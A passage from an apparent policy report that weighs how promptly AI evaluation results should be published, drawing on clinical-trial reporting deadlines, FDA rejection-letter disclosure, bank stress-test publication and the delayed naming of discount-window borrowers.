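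Legislators should also expect whoever benefited from a delay to respond when it ends. Publishers charged authors more to publish under the new rule, and of the nine agencies GAO examined, only NIH had formally analyzed or planned for the cost, despite years of public argument about it. Two of the other eight said they had done no analysis because their grant programs currently had no money. A developer that loses a promised period of confidentiality can't charge the government for open access, but in a voluntary program it can give the evaluator less access or fewer documents.

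The publishers' point about a zero embargo also applies to AI. An agency that releases results after a year and sees no harm has learned little about releasing them after a week, and if it sees no harm under a one-week rule, it has learned little about releasing them on launch day. It would learn more by shortening the delay in stages, or by assigning different delays to similar results and comparing the outcomes. NIH went from twelve months to none for every grantee at once, so it will be hard to tell whether a three-month embargo would have preserved the free option for authors.

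## Drug trials and rejection letters: delayed results in medicine

NIH's zero embargo turned into a wait of about ten weeks because authors deposited their manuscripts late and nobody checked promptly. American law on clinical trials sets a longer deadline and much heavier penalties, but its record is no better. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, enforces that law. It also holds results of its own, in letters telling companies why it rejected their drugs. It kept most of those letters confidential for decades and began publishing them in 2025.

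### A one-year deadline for trial results

In the early 2000s, it emerged that the drug company SmithKline Beecham had concealed trial results for its antidepressant paroxetine. The results showed that the drug did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project. Doctors had kept prescribing it without that information.

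The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires a trial's sponsor, the organization that starts and controls the trial, to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government registry. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) explains that the duty covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices with a link to the United States, except the earliest and smallest ones. Sponsors fill in standard tables showing who took part, the results for each main measure and any side effects.

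The sponsor must report the results within one year of the "primary completion date", when the last participant makes the final visit for the trial's main outcome. Because the deadline depends on the end of the trial and not on a product launch, the duty also covers drugs that never reach the market, which companies have the least reason to write about.

A sponsor can get more time through a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use that the trial tested, or in exceptional circumstances. The certificates have a time limit, so a company can't keep results private indefinitely by never winning approval. The FRONTIER Act's exception for AI models under confidentiality agreements has no time limit.

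A sponsor that misses the reporting deadline can be fined up to $10,000 a day, a figure that rises with inflation, and can lose federal grants or face prosecution. But before fining anyone, the FDA must send a private warning and wait 30 days, then post a public notice of noncompliance and wait another 30, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor that reports during either period can expect to avoid a fine, however late it is. For a sponsor that doesn't mind being late, the practical deadline is therefore about two months after the FDA's first letter.

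### How many sponsors met it

The government did not bring in regulations clarifying which trials the law covered until 2017, and the first results under them came due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) then checked every trial they could identify as due in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study in *The Lancet*. They downloaded the whole registry and applied the regulations' definitions to each entry. They left out doubtful cases and 666 trials with certificates of delay, which made up about one in seven of the trials more than a year past completion.

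| Status on September 16, 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| Total due | 4,209 | 100% |

The median trial reported after 424 days, 59 days late. The share reporting on time stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first deadlines. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reporting on time.

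After adjusting for other differences between the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors outside both industry and government, such as universities. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, probably because they have staff whose job is to file the results. However, overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company sponsored them. This pattern is consistent with universities tending to forget and some companies deciding not to report, but the registry doesn't record sponsors' motives.

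The deadline clearly had some effect, since reports from both groups rose steeply as it approached. After it passed, sponsors faced little pressure to report. Of the 2,487 trials that missed it, 61% had still reported nothing when the researchers counted, although some had only just become overdue.

Newer counts suggest some improvement. An internal FDA analysis, announced in April 2026, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers. An independent tracker put the missing share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by the campaign group TranspariMED. Both figures are below the 36.2% missing in 2019. Part of the fall must come from old trials having had more time to report late, so it doesn't show that more sponsors now meet the deadline. The set of trials covered has also changed, because a federal court ruled in February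 2020 that the law extends to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

*FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote when he ran the agency's drug center, describes two further audits. One found that reporting improved after the 2017 regulations, especially for NIH-funded studies. The other found that large companies generally did better than academic medical centers. Both found that many trials were still unreported.

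A result missing from the registry may still be public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, an audit of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, found registry results for 46% and journal articles for 69%. Within two years of completion, 58% had reported results in some form. Within five years 81% had, though that is a long wait for a doctor choosing a treatment. The law didn't cover all of these trials, so the figures are better evidence of how academics report results than of how often they break the law.

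### What enforcement did

DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. The Good Men Project's article puts the running total at more than $120 billion. The FDA has collected no fines, and both figures assume the full daily penalty on every overdue trial, which no agency would collect.

By July 2026, the enforcement table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* listed eight notices of noncompliance and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more, sent to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Eight notices for more than 3,000 apparently overdue trials is fewer than three per thousand. The true rate is lower because many other trials were overdue at some point and have since reported.

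The few notices the FDA sent seem to have worked. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group that petitioned the FDA to impose fines, describes them as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. The FDA's table records a response letter in six of the eight cases, between three and a half and ten months after the notice. The agency chooses which cases to pursue, so other sponsors might be less willing to comply, but there is no sign that the FDA tried enforcement and found it ineffective.

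TranspariMED blames the way Congress wrote the law. FDA staff have to search a trial's files to establish that the law covers it, so every notice takes a lot of work. In March 2026 the agency tried a less laborious approach and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trial results appeared to be overdue. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* notes that reporting rates had already risen substantially in Europe after the drug regulator there began sending reminders, even though it had no power to enforce them.

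Email reminders can help when sponsors have forgotten to report their results, but they do much less when a company wants to keep its results private. TranspariMED, which had suggested the emails, expects them to bring in hundreds of missing results and plans to count how many arrive. DeVito told Undark that he worries the mailing will be a one-off.

For more than a third of the trials in the *Lancet* study, the one-year delay had become open-ended. Like the large drug companies in this record, frontier AI developers are few and well staffed, and would probably file most reports on time. But a developer may occasionally have a report it badly wants to withhold, and a penalty that starts only after two warnings is a poor deterrent. It would be simpler for the agency to hold the results and publish them itself, because it would not have to pursue developers for them. The FDA already holds its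 rejection letters and can publish them itself.

### What companies said about their rejections

When the FDA finishes a review and decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies, usually in safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, and may include recommended fixes. The company can then do more work and apply again.

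For most of the letters' history, the company alone decided what to tell the public. FDA staff could compare the company's press release with the letter but could not comment publicly. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said it drove them "crazy" when companies issued releases that "bear a not-exact relationship" with the letter, according to BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*.

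In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Lurie and colleagues, a team of FDA researchers, listed every reason the agency had given for refusing approval in 61 letters and looked for each one in the company's press release. The releases reflected 93 of 687 reasons, or 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column in Life Science Leader by the campaigner Josh Morrison. The FDA's summary of the study adds that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the agency had asked for a new clinical trial, companies did not mention it about 40% of the time.

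The 14% figure sounds worse than it is, because an average letter gave 11 reasons and most readers wouldn't want a press release to list them all. Companies also left out requests for a new trial in roughly two cases out of five, which is harder to excuse. A new trial can take years and may cost more than a small company has, so such a request is close to the most important thing an investor could learn from the letter.

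Companies disclosed even less about a harsher kind of letter, the refuse-to-file letter, which the FDA sends when it won't begin a full review of an application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these letters. Companies had disclosed the existence of 16. The 103 letters contained 644 reasons for refusal, of which companies had disclosed 35, or 5%. Most of the reasons were scientific problems rather than missing forms.

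FDA employees wrote both studies, and the agency has an interest in showing that companies misdescribe its decisions. Someone also has to judge whether a vague sentence in a press release matches a reason in a letter. But even generous matching would leave a very large gap between the press releases and the letters.

This is probably the best available evidence on how a company summarizes an official finding against its own product when readers can't see the original. AI developers also write their own public summaries under the state laws, but those laws list topics to cover. Drug companies were free to choose their subjects, so an AI developer's summary should be somewhat fuller. However, the drug companies mostly misled by omission, and California's ban on false statements doesn't cover a summary that is accurate but incomplete.

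### The FDA begins to publish

The FDA had considered publishing the letters long before it did. An internal task force proposed it in 2010, but drug companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the agency took no action. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, favored publication before taking office but then decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections.

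| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | The FDA publishes more than 200 letters about drugs that it later approved |
| September 4, 2025 | It publishes 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and plans to release new letters in real time |
| April 20, 2026 | An unnamed drug company petitions the FDA to stop |
| April 2026 | The FDA pauses publication |
| July 10, 2026 | It publishes 14 letters, days after confirming the pause |
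| November 12, 2026 | Fierce Pharma reports that publication appears to have paused again |

The first batch of letters revealed little. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that the vast majority were already on FDA websites, in the files the agency posts when it approves a drug. In effect, the old policy tied release to an event, the drug's approval, so letters about drugs that never won approval stayed private for good.

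The September batch was the real change because it included letters about drugs still under review or abandoned. The public had never had access to such letters before, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025).

The FDA released rejection letters in real time for about seven months. The newest letter in the database before the pause was dated April 22, 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, left in May. The agency resumed releases in July, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* reported that the oldest letter in the backlog was dated April 23, so it came out after 78 days. The newest, about a cancer treatment from Hengrui and Elevar, came out the day Hengrui announced the rejection.

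FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), published on October 2, committed the agency to being as forthcoming as possible about the science behind its decisions. Six weeks later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing rejection letters again. A company that received a rejection letter in 2026 couldn't have known whether FDA would publish it the same day, three months later or never.

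### Trade secrets and redaction

The companies argue that publishing a rejection letter can illegally reveal an application that a company never disclosed, because FDA regulations treat an application's existence as confidential. Jungman told an industry conference that publishing some letters was "just not legal" for this reason. According to RAPS's *Expert*, Arnold & Porter lawyer Eva Temkin argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs also violates the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies change their rules.

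The FDA proposed a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the letters' contents. These steps suggest that the agency is not fully sure of its legal position.

The other part concerns the letters' contents. The April petition, described in BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*, argues that federal law requires the FDA to protect such competitively sensitive information. As one example, it cites a letter to Immedica Pharma that it says showed competitors how to win approval.

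The FDA responds that it redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing. This works well for a manufacturing process or a chemical formula, because staff can black out the passage and leave the verdict readable. It works less well for the complaint that the letters give competitors a roadmap. Criticism that a trial was too short or measured the wrong outcome is useful to a rival, but it is also the reason for the rejection. If the FDA removed everything that could help a competitor, patients and investors would again have to rely on the company's press release.

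Whether such a sentence deserves protection depends on whose information it is. The company paid for the trial and learned from the failure. But the judgment about what counts as adequate evidence belongs to the FDA, and it is hard to see why the first company to hear a public agency's standards should own them. The petitioner's survey found that companies had never disclosed or acknowledged many of the rejections. This shows that the letters contained private information, but it also weakens the petitioner's case a little, because it shows that the public had been missing a great deal.

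The petition's procedural request is easier to accept. It asks the FDA to notify a company before publishing its letter, allow 10 days for objections, and explain in writing if it publishes despite them. Advance notice would let the company catch redaction mistakes before publication and release its reply on the same day as the letter. Capricor Therapeutics complained that the FDA gave it no warning before publishing its letter and had misread its data.

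Ten days is a negligible delay for a drug that will need months or years of further work. For an AI model whose traffic halves every six weeks, the same delay would reduce the result's value by about 15%, which is noticeable but tolerable if the delay prevents a serious leak.

The larger burden is the staff time that redaction takes. Jungman said that the FDA had earlier considered letting companies negotiate redactions but concluded that it lacked the staff. She added that employees could face criminal liability for releasing confidential information. Under Makary, she said, the agency solved the staffing problem by leaving the companies out. The petition followed. Morrison's column raises the possibility of using AI to help with redaction, which could make it faster and more consistent, although an employee would presumably still have to answer for mistakes.

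Europe reduces the problem by publishing in stages. Worst Pills, Best Pills News describes the timetable of the European Medicines Agency, which recommends whether to approve drugs in the European Union. After a negative recommendation, the agency publishes a short question-and-answer document on the Friday after the committee's meeting. The full documentation follows two weeks after the European Commission's final decision. The public therefore learns of the recommendation within days, without waiting for the full documentation.

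### Investors and rivals

Analysts say that investors like the new policy. Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen called their reaction "unanimously positive" in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, because a company can't easily misstate the FDA's reasons when anyone can read them. The same article reports that, according to analysts, companies have become more forthcoming about rejections since July 2025. That benefit would matter more than the letters themselves, since far more people read companies' announcements. But these are analysts' impressions, not measurements of share prices, and the analysts' clients benefit from free information.

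The effect of publishing a letter is hard to measure when it appears on the same day as the company's announcement, as Hengrui's did, because a fall in the share price may reflect only the rejection itself. Letters posted weeks after the company announced its rejection offer a better test, since any price movement on the day of posting would show how much the announcement had left out. Some of the 89 letters from September 2025 and the backlog from July 2026 should qualify. A researcher could also repeat the *BMJ* comparison on announcements from before and after July 2025.

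The dispute centers on how publishing rejection letters affects rival developers, and both sides predict much the same effect. The FDA says that companies repeat each other's mistakes because nobody shares the lessons of a rejection. The petitioner says that competitors will learn from its failures. If they do, patients may get working drugs sooner, and the company that failed first loses some of its lead. Publication would do harm on balance if that loss discouraged companies from attempting difficult drugs. Fifteen months of on-and-off publication is too short a time to show whether it does, because drug development is slow.

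### How close the parallel with AI testing is

Rejection letters are the closest case here to government AI testing. In both, a public body examines a private product before sale, using information the company would not otherwise share, and reaches a finding the company may dislike. The MONITOR Act would increase the resemblance, because AI developers could then receive refusals too.

The largest difference is that AI models are replaced faster than drugs. RP1, a melanoma drug from the company Replimune, has been rejected twice, and the Hengrui and Elevar treatment three times. A resubmitted drug is usually the same molecule, so an old rejection letter still describes the product under review. A frontier AI model may have a successor before its developer has finished disputing redactions. A 78-day delay in releasing one letter in 2026 made little difference to anyone's treatment, but an AI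 result would lose about 72% of its value in that time at the rate in Vercel's usage data.

Secrecy also harms different people in the two fields. A company can't sell a drug that the FDA has rejected, so hiding the rejection mainly harms investors, rival developers and patients considering a trial. American AI testing is formally voluntary, and a company can sell a model whatever the testers found. Customers would then be using the model without knowing the findings, which makes the case for prompt disclosure stronger for AI than for drugs.

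However, publishing the deficiencies in a drug application, such as a trial that was too small, is rarely dangerous. An AI report may describe a way around a safeguard still in use, and an agency could do serious harm if it redacted that report as imperfectly as the FDA's critics say the FDA redacted the Immedica letter. A small testing body would also have fewer people to do the redacting. It could follow the European approach and write the public finding as a separate document from the start, with exploitable details in a confidential annex. The public would then not have to wait for staff to remove dangerous details from a finished report.

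Much of the FDA's trouble came from changing the terms after companies had applied under a rule that promised confidentiality. An AI testing body could avoid that by stating before the first test what it will publish and when. CAISI's agreements with developers would be an obvious place to state this, but the program is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign.

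## Bank stress tests and emergency loans: how markets respond to official findings

The evidence on how investors react to the FDA's published rejection letters consists of analysts' impressions. Researchers have been able to measure how investors react to findings about banks, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests the largest banks every year and publishes each bank's result. But the Fed keeps examiners' ratings of the same banks confidential, and it names the banks that borrow from its emergency lending window only after about two years.

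### The stress test

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In a stress test, the regulator estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario had unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by 30% and share prices falling by 58%. The Fed puts these figures and detailed data from the banks into its own models, which project each bank's income and its losses on each type of loan.

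A stress test's main result is the lowest level a bank's capital reaches, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that the 32 banks in that year's test would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still above the 4.5% minimum.

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) explains how ordinary bank examinations differ from stress tests. Examiners look mostly at losses that have already happened and sum up the bank's condition in a score from 1 to 5, which the public never sees. An investor can look up what a bank might lose on credit cards in a hypothetical recession, but not the score examiners gave it for its current condition.

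The Fed ran the first stress test during the financial crisis. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor and then at the Treasury, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that by the fall of 2008, large banks could not credibly say how much they stood to lose on mortgages, and investors assumed the worst. Regulators tested 19 institutions, described their method on April 24, 2009, and published each bank's result on May 7. Ten banks had six months to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Nine of them raised it privately, and bank shares recovered.

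Publication achieved this with the help of the Treasury's promise of capital to any bank that could not raise it, which meant that each bad result came with a remedy. The wait for the results also had a drawback, because bank shares swung as investors guessed at what the test would reveal. Announcing that a result exists but withholding it is likely to prompt similar guessing.

The Fed began yearly stress tests in 2011. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) reports that the Fed described that year's exercise but published nothing about individual banks. Some banks then revealed that the Fed had objected to their plans to pay shareholders. Since 2012, the Fed has published results for each bank.

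### The 2025 and 2026 changes

Since 2020, a bank's stress test result has also determined how much extra capital it must hold, which led to a dispute over the Fed's models. The Fed already published a description of the models each year, but bank trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios as proposals and take public comment.

The Fed largely gave way. It proposed changes in 2025, then in February 2026 froze the banks' extra requirements until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that the public had commented on. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed approved the final rules by a 6-1 vote on September 30. The Fed will now invite comment each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models.

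From 2028 the Fed will also set each bank's requirement from the average of its two latest results. It expects the changes together to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. A drawback of averaging is that when a bank's projected losses jump, its requirement will at first reflect only half the increase. The trade associations dropped their lawsuit on December 3, as Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

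Barr cast the dissenting vote. He had compared fully disclosing the models to handing out exam questions in advance. He pointed to the late 2010s, when some banks used such knowledge to buy cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they offered little real protection because renewing them in an actual downturn would have become prohibitively expensive.

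Banks gamed the tests while part of the models was still private, so secrecy had not prevented gaming either. A bank can also reasonably complain if it can't check a formula that sets a binding requirement. But Barr's worry about the comment process is hard to dismiss, since banks will object when a model overstates their losses but not when it understates them.

AI testers have the same reason to keep their test questions private. For more than a decade, the Fed published its stress test results without publishing the whole test.

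### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to find out whether investors learn anything from an announcement. They use past data to estimate how a bank's shares usually move with the market, then use that pattern to predict the shares' return around the announcement. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is called the abnormal return.

Suppose the shares of two banks usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. The Fed publishes its results, and the market rises by 1%.

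| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Actual return | +3.2% | −0.8% |
| Abnormal return | +2.0% | −2.0% |

Suppose one bank's shares return 2% more than predicted when stress test results are published, and another's return 2% less. The average abnormal return is zero, so a simple event study would show no news in the results, even though investors revised their view of both banks. The average size of the moves, ignoring their signs, is 2%. Share prices also stray from their predicted path on ordinary days, so the researcher compares that 2% with the usual figure. If the usual figure is 1%, the announcement moved prices about twice as far as normal.

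In a 2017 finance journal article, Flannery and colleagues applied this method to nine disclosures between 2009 and 2015. They used 120 days of earlier data to predict returns, then measured actual returns over the three days around each announcement. For comparison, they did the same for large banks that the Fed had not tested.

| Measure | Tested banks | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal return, with signs | +0.87% | +0.76% |
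| Average abnormal return, ignoring signs | 2.75% | 2.38% |
| Dates with unusually large moves, ignoring signs | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The tested banks' shares also traded more than the market's overall activity would predict on all nine dates, and significantly more on seven. Riskier and more indebted banks had the largest reactions, which makes sense if the results help investors judge which banks would survive a recession.

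Shares of the untested banks also moved, even though the Fed had published nothing about those banks. They moved further if they usually rose and fell with shares of the tested banks. Investors apparently used findings about one bank to judge similar ones. Something like this probably happens with AI models that share methods or weaknesses. If so, withholding one developer's result also deprives other developers' customers of useful information.

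### What a price reaction proves

A price reaction shows that traders learned something, but not what they learned. If a bank's shares rise after a good stress-test result, investors may have learned that the bank is stronger than they thought, or only that the Fed will let it pay larger dividends.

*The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) separates the market's reaction to stress test results from its reaction to the Fed's power to act on them. From 2013 to 2019, the Fed published results in two rounds about a week apart. The first round had no direct consequences for the banks, while in the second the Fed could block payments to shareholders. The Fed usually released results at 4:30 p.m., half an hour after the stock market closed, so Guerrieri and Modugno could measure the change in share prices between that day's close and the next morning's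 opening.

After the first round, share prices rose for banks whose projected capital had improved from the previous year, and the cost of insuring their debt against default fell. That cost depends on whether a bank survives, not on how much it pays shareholders. After the second round, share prices fell when the Fed rejected a bank's plan, but the cost of default insurance did not change systematically. The first round therefore seems to have given investors new information about the banks' strength.

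Flannery and colleagues had found little unusual movement in the cost of default insurance after 2009. Both findings can be right, because the later study tested whether each bank's cost moved in the direction of its stress test result, and even small movements can do that consistently.

The June 2026 stress test results provide another way to examine how markets respond to official findings. The Fed had already frozen banks' capital requirements and decided not to use the 2026 results to set later requirements, so any price movement would have had little to do with them.

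Even clear evidence that a disclosure gave investors new information does not prove that publishing it was worthwhile. Investors respond to an official mistake as readily as to an accurate finding, and much of the immediate effect of a jump in share price is to move money from some traders to others. The social benefit has to come from how people respond to the information, for example when a bank raises capital or a lender avoids a weak borrower.

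A weak market reaction doesn't prove that publishing official findings was useless. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that by May 2009 investors had mostly worked out which banks would be found short of capital, though not by how much. Official confirmation may still have helped to end the panic. A bank that expects its result to become public may also fix its problems before the announcement, and an event study would not capture that benefit.

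These studies show that promptly published results give traders new information, so a delay would keep traders uninformed for a while. None of the studies compares prompt publication with delayed publication, so they can't show how much damage a delay would do.

### When publishing helps and when it harms

The usual argument for publication is market discipline. If investors can see that a bank is taking large risks, they charge it more for funding, and a bank that expects this takes fewer risks. Goldstein and Sapra point to the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, which recorded their mortgages at original cost. This hid the losses from rising interest rates. Recording the mortgages at market value would have exposed the problem earlier, and the government could have resolved it for less money.

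Publishing stress test results also constrains the regulator, which can't quietly spare a weak bank once everyone has seen its result. This holds even if investors learn nothing new about the bank. The same argument applies to secret AI reviews, where critics fear that officials may favor some developers.

But more information can leave everyone worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that people can insure each other only against things they don't yet know. Suppose two banks each need assets worth at least 100, and a bank below that level suffers a run that costs it another 20. One bank will turn out to have 130 and the other 80, but neither knows which it is. If they agree in advance to pool their assets and split them equally, each ends up with 105 and both are safe.

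If the regulator publishes the two figures before the banks have agreed to share, the bank with 130 has no reason to do so. The bank with 80 suffers a run and ends up with 60, so the two together have 190 instead of 210. Before the figures came out, each bank could expect 105 with the agreement and 95 without it, so both would have preferred secrecy.

Secrecy no longer prevents runs when banks are weak on average. Suppose three banks have 120, 80 and 70. Their average is 90, so pooling everything would save none of them. If the regulator says nothing, the banks will not agree to pool, and two suffer runs. If the regulator publishes every figure, the strongest bank stays out and the same two suffer runs.

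The regulator can do better by revealing only which bank has 70. The other two still don't know which of them is stronger, but they know that their average is 100. They pool their assets, and only one bank suffers a run.

In *Stress tests and information disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) show that in the general case the best policy may be full disclosure, no disclosure, a single pass mark or something more complicated, depending on conditions. In the simple case that Goldstein and Sapra describe, the regulator should disclose nothing in good times and only enough in bad times to get banks dealing with each other again.

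In these examples, the harm comes from publishing before the banks make their agreement. Publishing afterward would not harm them, provided the old figures could not be used to predict how the banks would fare next time. The theory therefore gives some support for delaying publication, but only where people are sharing a risk and the result determines who will lose.

Goldstein and Sapra list other drawbacks of disclosure. Bank managers may choose assets that look good in the test instead of better long-term loans. Depositors may put too much weight on an official number because they know other depositors are reading it too. And analysts may stop doing their own research, in which case the regulator would lose market prices as a useful independent check.

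Flannery and colleagues looked for some of these harms and did not find them. The banks in the original test each gained more than four analysts relative to other large banks, and the analysts' forecasts did not become less accurate. Tested banks did not significantly change their mix of loans in response to the results or reduce their lending to each other.

That last finding is some evidence against the Hirshleifer effect, because the theory predicts the most harm in calm years and the Fed published throughout a calm period. But banks have held far more cash at the Fed since 2008 and have needed fewer loans from one another, so there was less lending to disrupt. Few banks failed the tests after 2009, and the researchers could see only broad categories of loans. Two of the three researchers worked at the New York Fed, and both researchers on the later study worked at the Fed's board in Washington.

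Goldstein and Sapra mostly set aside the loss of secrets to competitors, the cost that dominates the argument over drug rejection letters. They reason that rivals largely gain what the disclosing company loses, so a regulator concerned with the whole economy should not mind much. This reasoning is weaker for industries that depend on research, where companies may invest less if rivals can copy the results. But it seems right for a safety finding that contains no technical secrets.

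### The two-year wait for borrowers' names

The Fed also lends to banks directly through its discount window, where a sound bank that is short of cash can borrow against collateral, usually for a short time. The Fed wants banks to use the window when they need it, but many avoid it because of stigma, which the Dallas Fed describes as the perception that depositors, investors or others will punish a bank for borrowing.

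If depositors take an emergency loan as a sign of trouble and withdraw their money, they create the trouble they feared. A bank that expects this will put off borrowing, perhaps until a loan can no longer save it. Scott argues in *Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window* that the stigma of borrowing matters most in a crisis, when one bank's failure can spread to others.

For most of its history, the Fed did not name its borrowers. In 2008, reporters at Bloomberg News requested records of its crisis lending under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Fed refused, warning that disclosure would stigmatize the banks. Bloomberg sued and won in two courts. In March 2011, the Supreme Court declined to hear the banks' appeal, and the Fed released thousands of pages about loans that were by then one to nearly four years old.

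Congress had meanwhile set a fixed delay for later loans in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed publishes the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral at the end of the eighth quarter after the one in which it made the loan, which is 24 to 27 months later. Publication is the default, and a bank can't ask for a longer delay.

The 2011 release was useful to researchers because banks had borrowed without expecting to be named. Kleymenova (2013), in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, collected the records by hand and found that disclosure lowered the banks' cost of capital. The gap between buying and selling prices for their shares narrowed, and their borrowing became cheaper. Investors may have suspected something worse, or may have valued having less uncertainty.

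Kleymenova also found that banks afterward held more cash-like assets and fewer risky ones. This could be beneficial, since such banks are less likely to need rescuing, or harmful, if they were giving up good loans only to avoid the embarrassment of borrowing from the discount window. Kleymenova interprets the change as an attempt to stay away from the window, which is what the disclosure delay is meant to prevent.

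The study suggests that naming borrowers after a year or more did not turn investors against them. It is weak evidence about immediate disclosure, because the names came out after the worst of the crisis, when readers already knew which borrowers had survived. Publishing the same list in October 2008 might have started runs.

Later research is mixed on whether banks are right to fear that borrowing will make them look weak. Ennis and Klee (2021) studied loans from 2010 to 2017 and found that, among banks with access to the discount window, larger banks and those with fewer cash-like assets tended to borrow more. A loan therefore reveals a little about a bank, and depositors who react to one are not entirely irrational.

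Discount window borrowing rose notably from 2022, according to *The Recent Rise in Discount Window Borrowing*, a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. The two-year disclosure rule was the same before and after, so other factors must matter more to a bank's decision to borrow. Large banks also prepare to borrow without drawing attention. Gorton, Ross and Ross report in *Where Collateral Sleeps* that the largest banks routinely place 28% of their unpledged assets with the Fed as collateral so they can borrow immediately.

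No one seems to have shown that two years is the right delay before disclosing which banks took emergency loans. A bank that fears exposure might behave the same way if the delay were one year, and secrecy makes it hard for any bank to learn whether recent borrowers suffered.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

A bank can fail because people believe it will. Suppose it has made loans worth 100 and owes depositors 90. It is solvent, but if all the depositors want their money today and it can sell the loans for only 80, it fails, and those who withdrew first were right to do so. An alarming official finding, even a wrong one, can therefore cause a bank to fail by prompting depositors to withdraw.

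If customers abandon a model because testers found weak safeguards, the safeguards do not become weaker, so a poor AI evaluation has no exact equivalent of a bank run. The developer may still lose revenue it needed for repairs, and investors may leave a company that depends on raising more money. But these effects take weeks or months, which gives the developer time to answer a mistaken finding. Fear of a run is the best argument for secrecy in banking, but it is a weak argument for keeping AI evaluations secret.

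Insurance offers a closer parallel to the Hirshleifer effect. Developers unsure of their models' dangers might buy liability cover at similar prices, and publishing test results would raise the price for a developer whose model did badly. Luck determined how the banks fared in the two-bank example, but a developer has considerable control over its safeguards, so a higher premium would give it a reason to improve them.

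It also matters what the banking rules actually delay.

| Information | When the public sees it |
|---|---|
| A bank's stress-test result | When the Fed announces the year's results |
| The names of discount-window borrowers | After 24 to 27 months |
| An examiner's rating | Never |

An AI evaluation most closely resembles a bank stress test, since both test a private firm on hypothetical scenarios and compare it with others on a common standard. The Fed publishes stress test results with no embargo. It normally asks banks to wait two business days before announcing their dividend plans, so that every bank has time to understand its result, but this does not delay publication of the results.

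The two-year delay protects banks that ask for emergency loans. An AI developer might ask the government for help after someone stole a model's weights or found a flaw the developer could not fix alone, and it might ask sooner if its name would stay private for a while. A similar delay could work for the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models under Executive Order 14409. Attackers would gain little from an old list, but outsiders could still check it for favoritism.

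Two years would be far too long for an evaluation that customers are meant to use, given how quickly developers replace their models.

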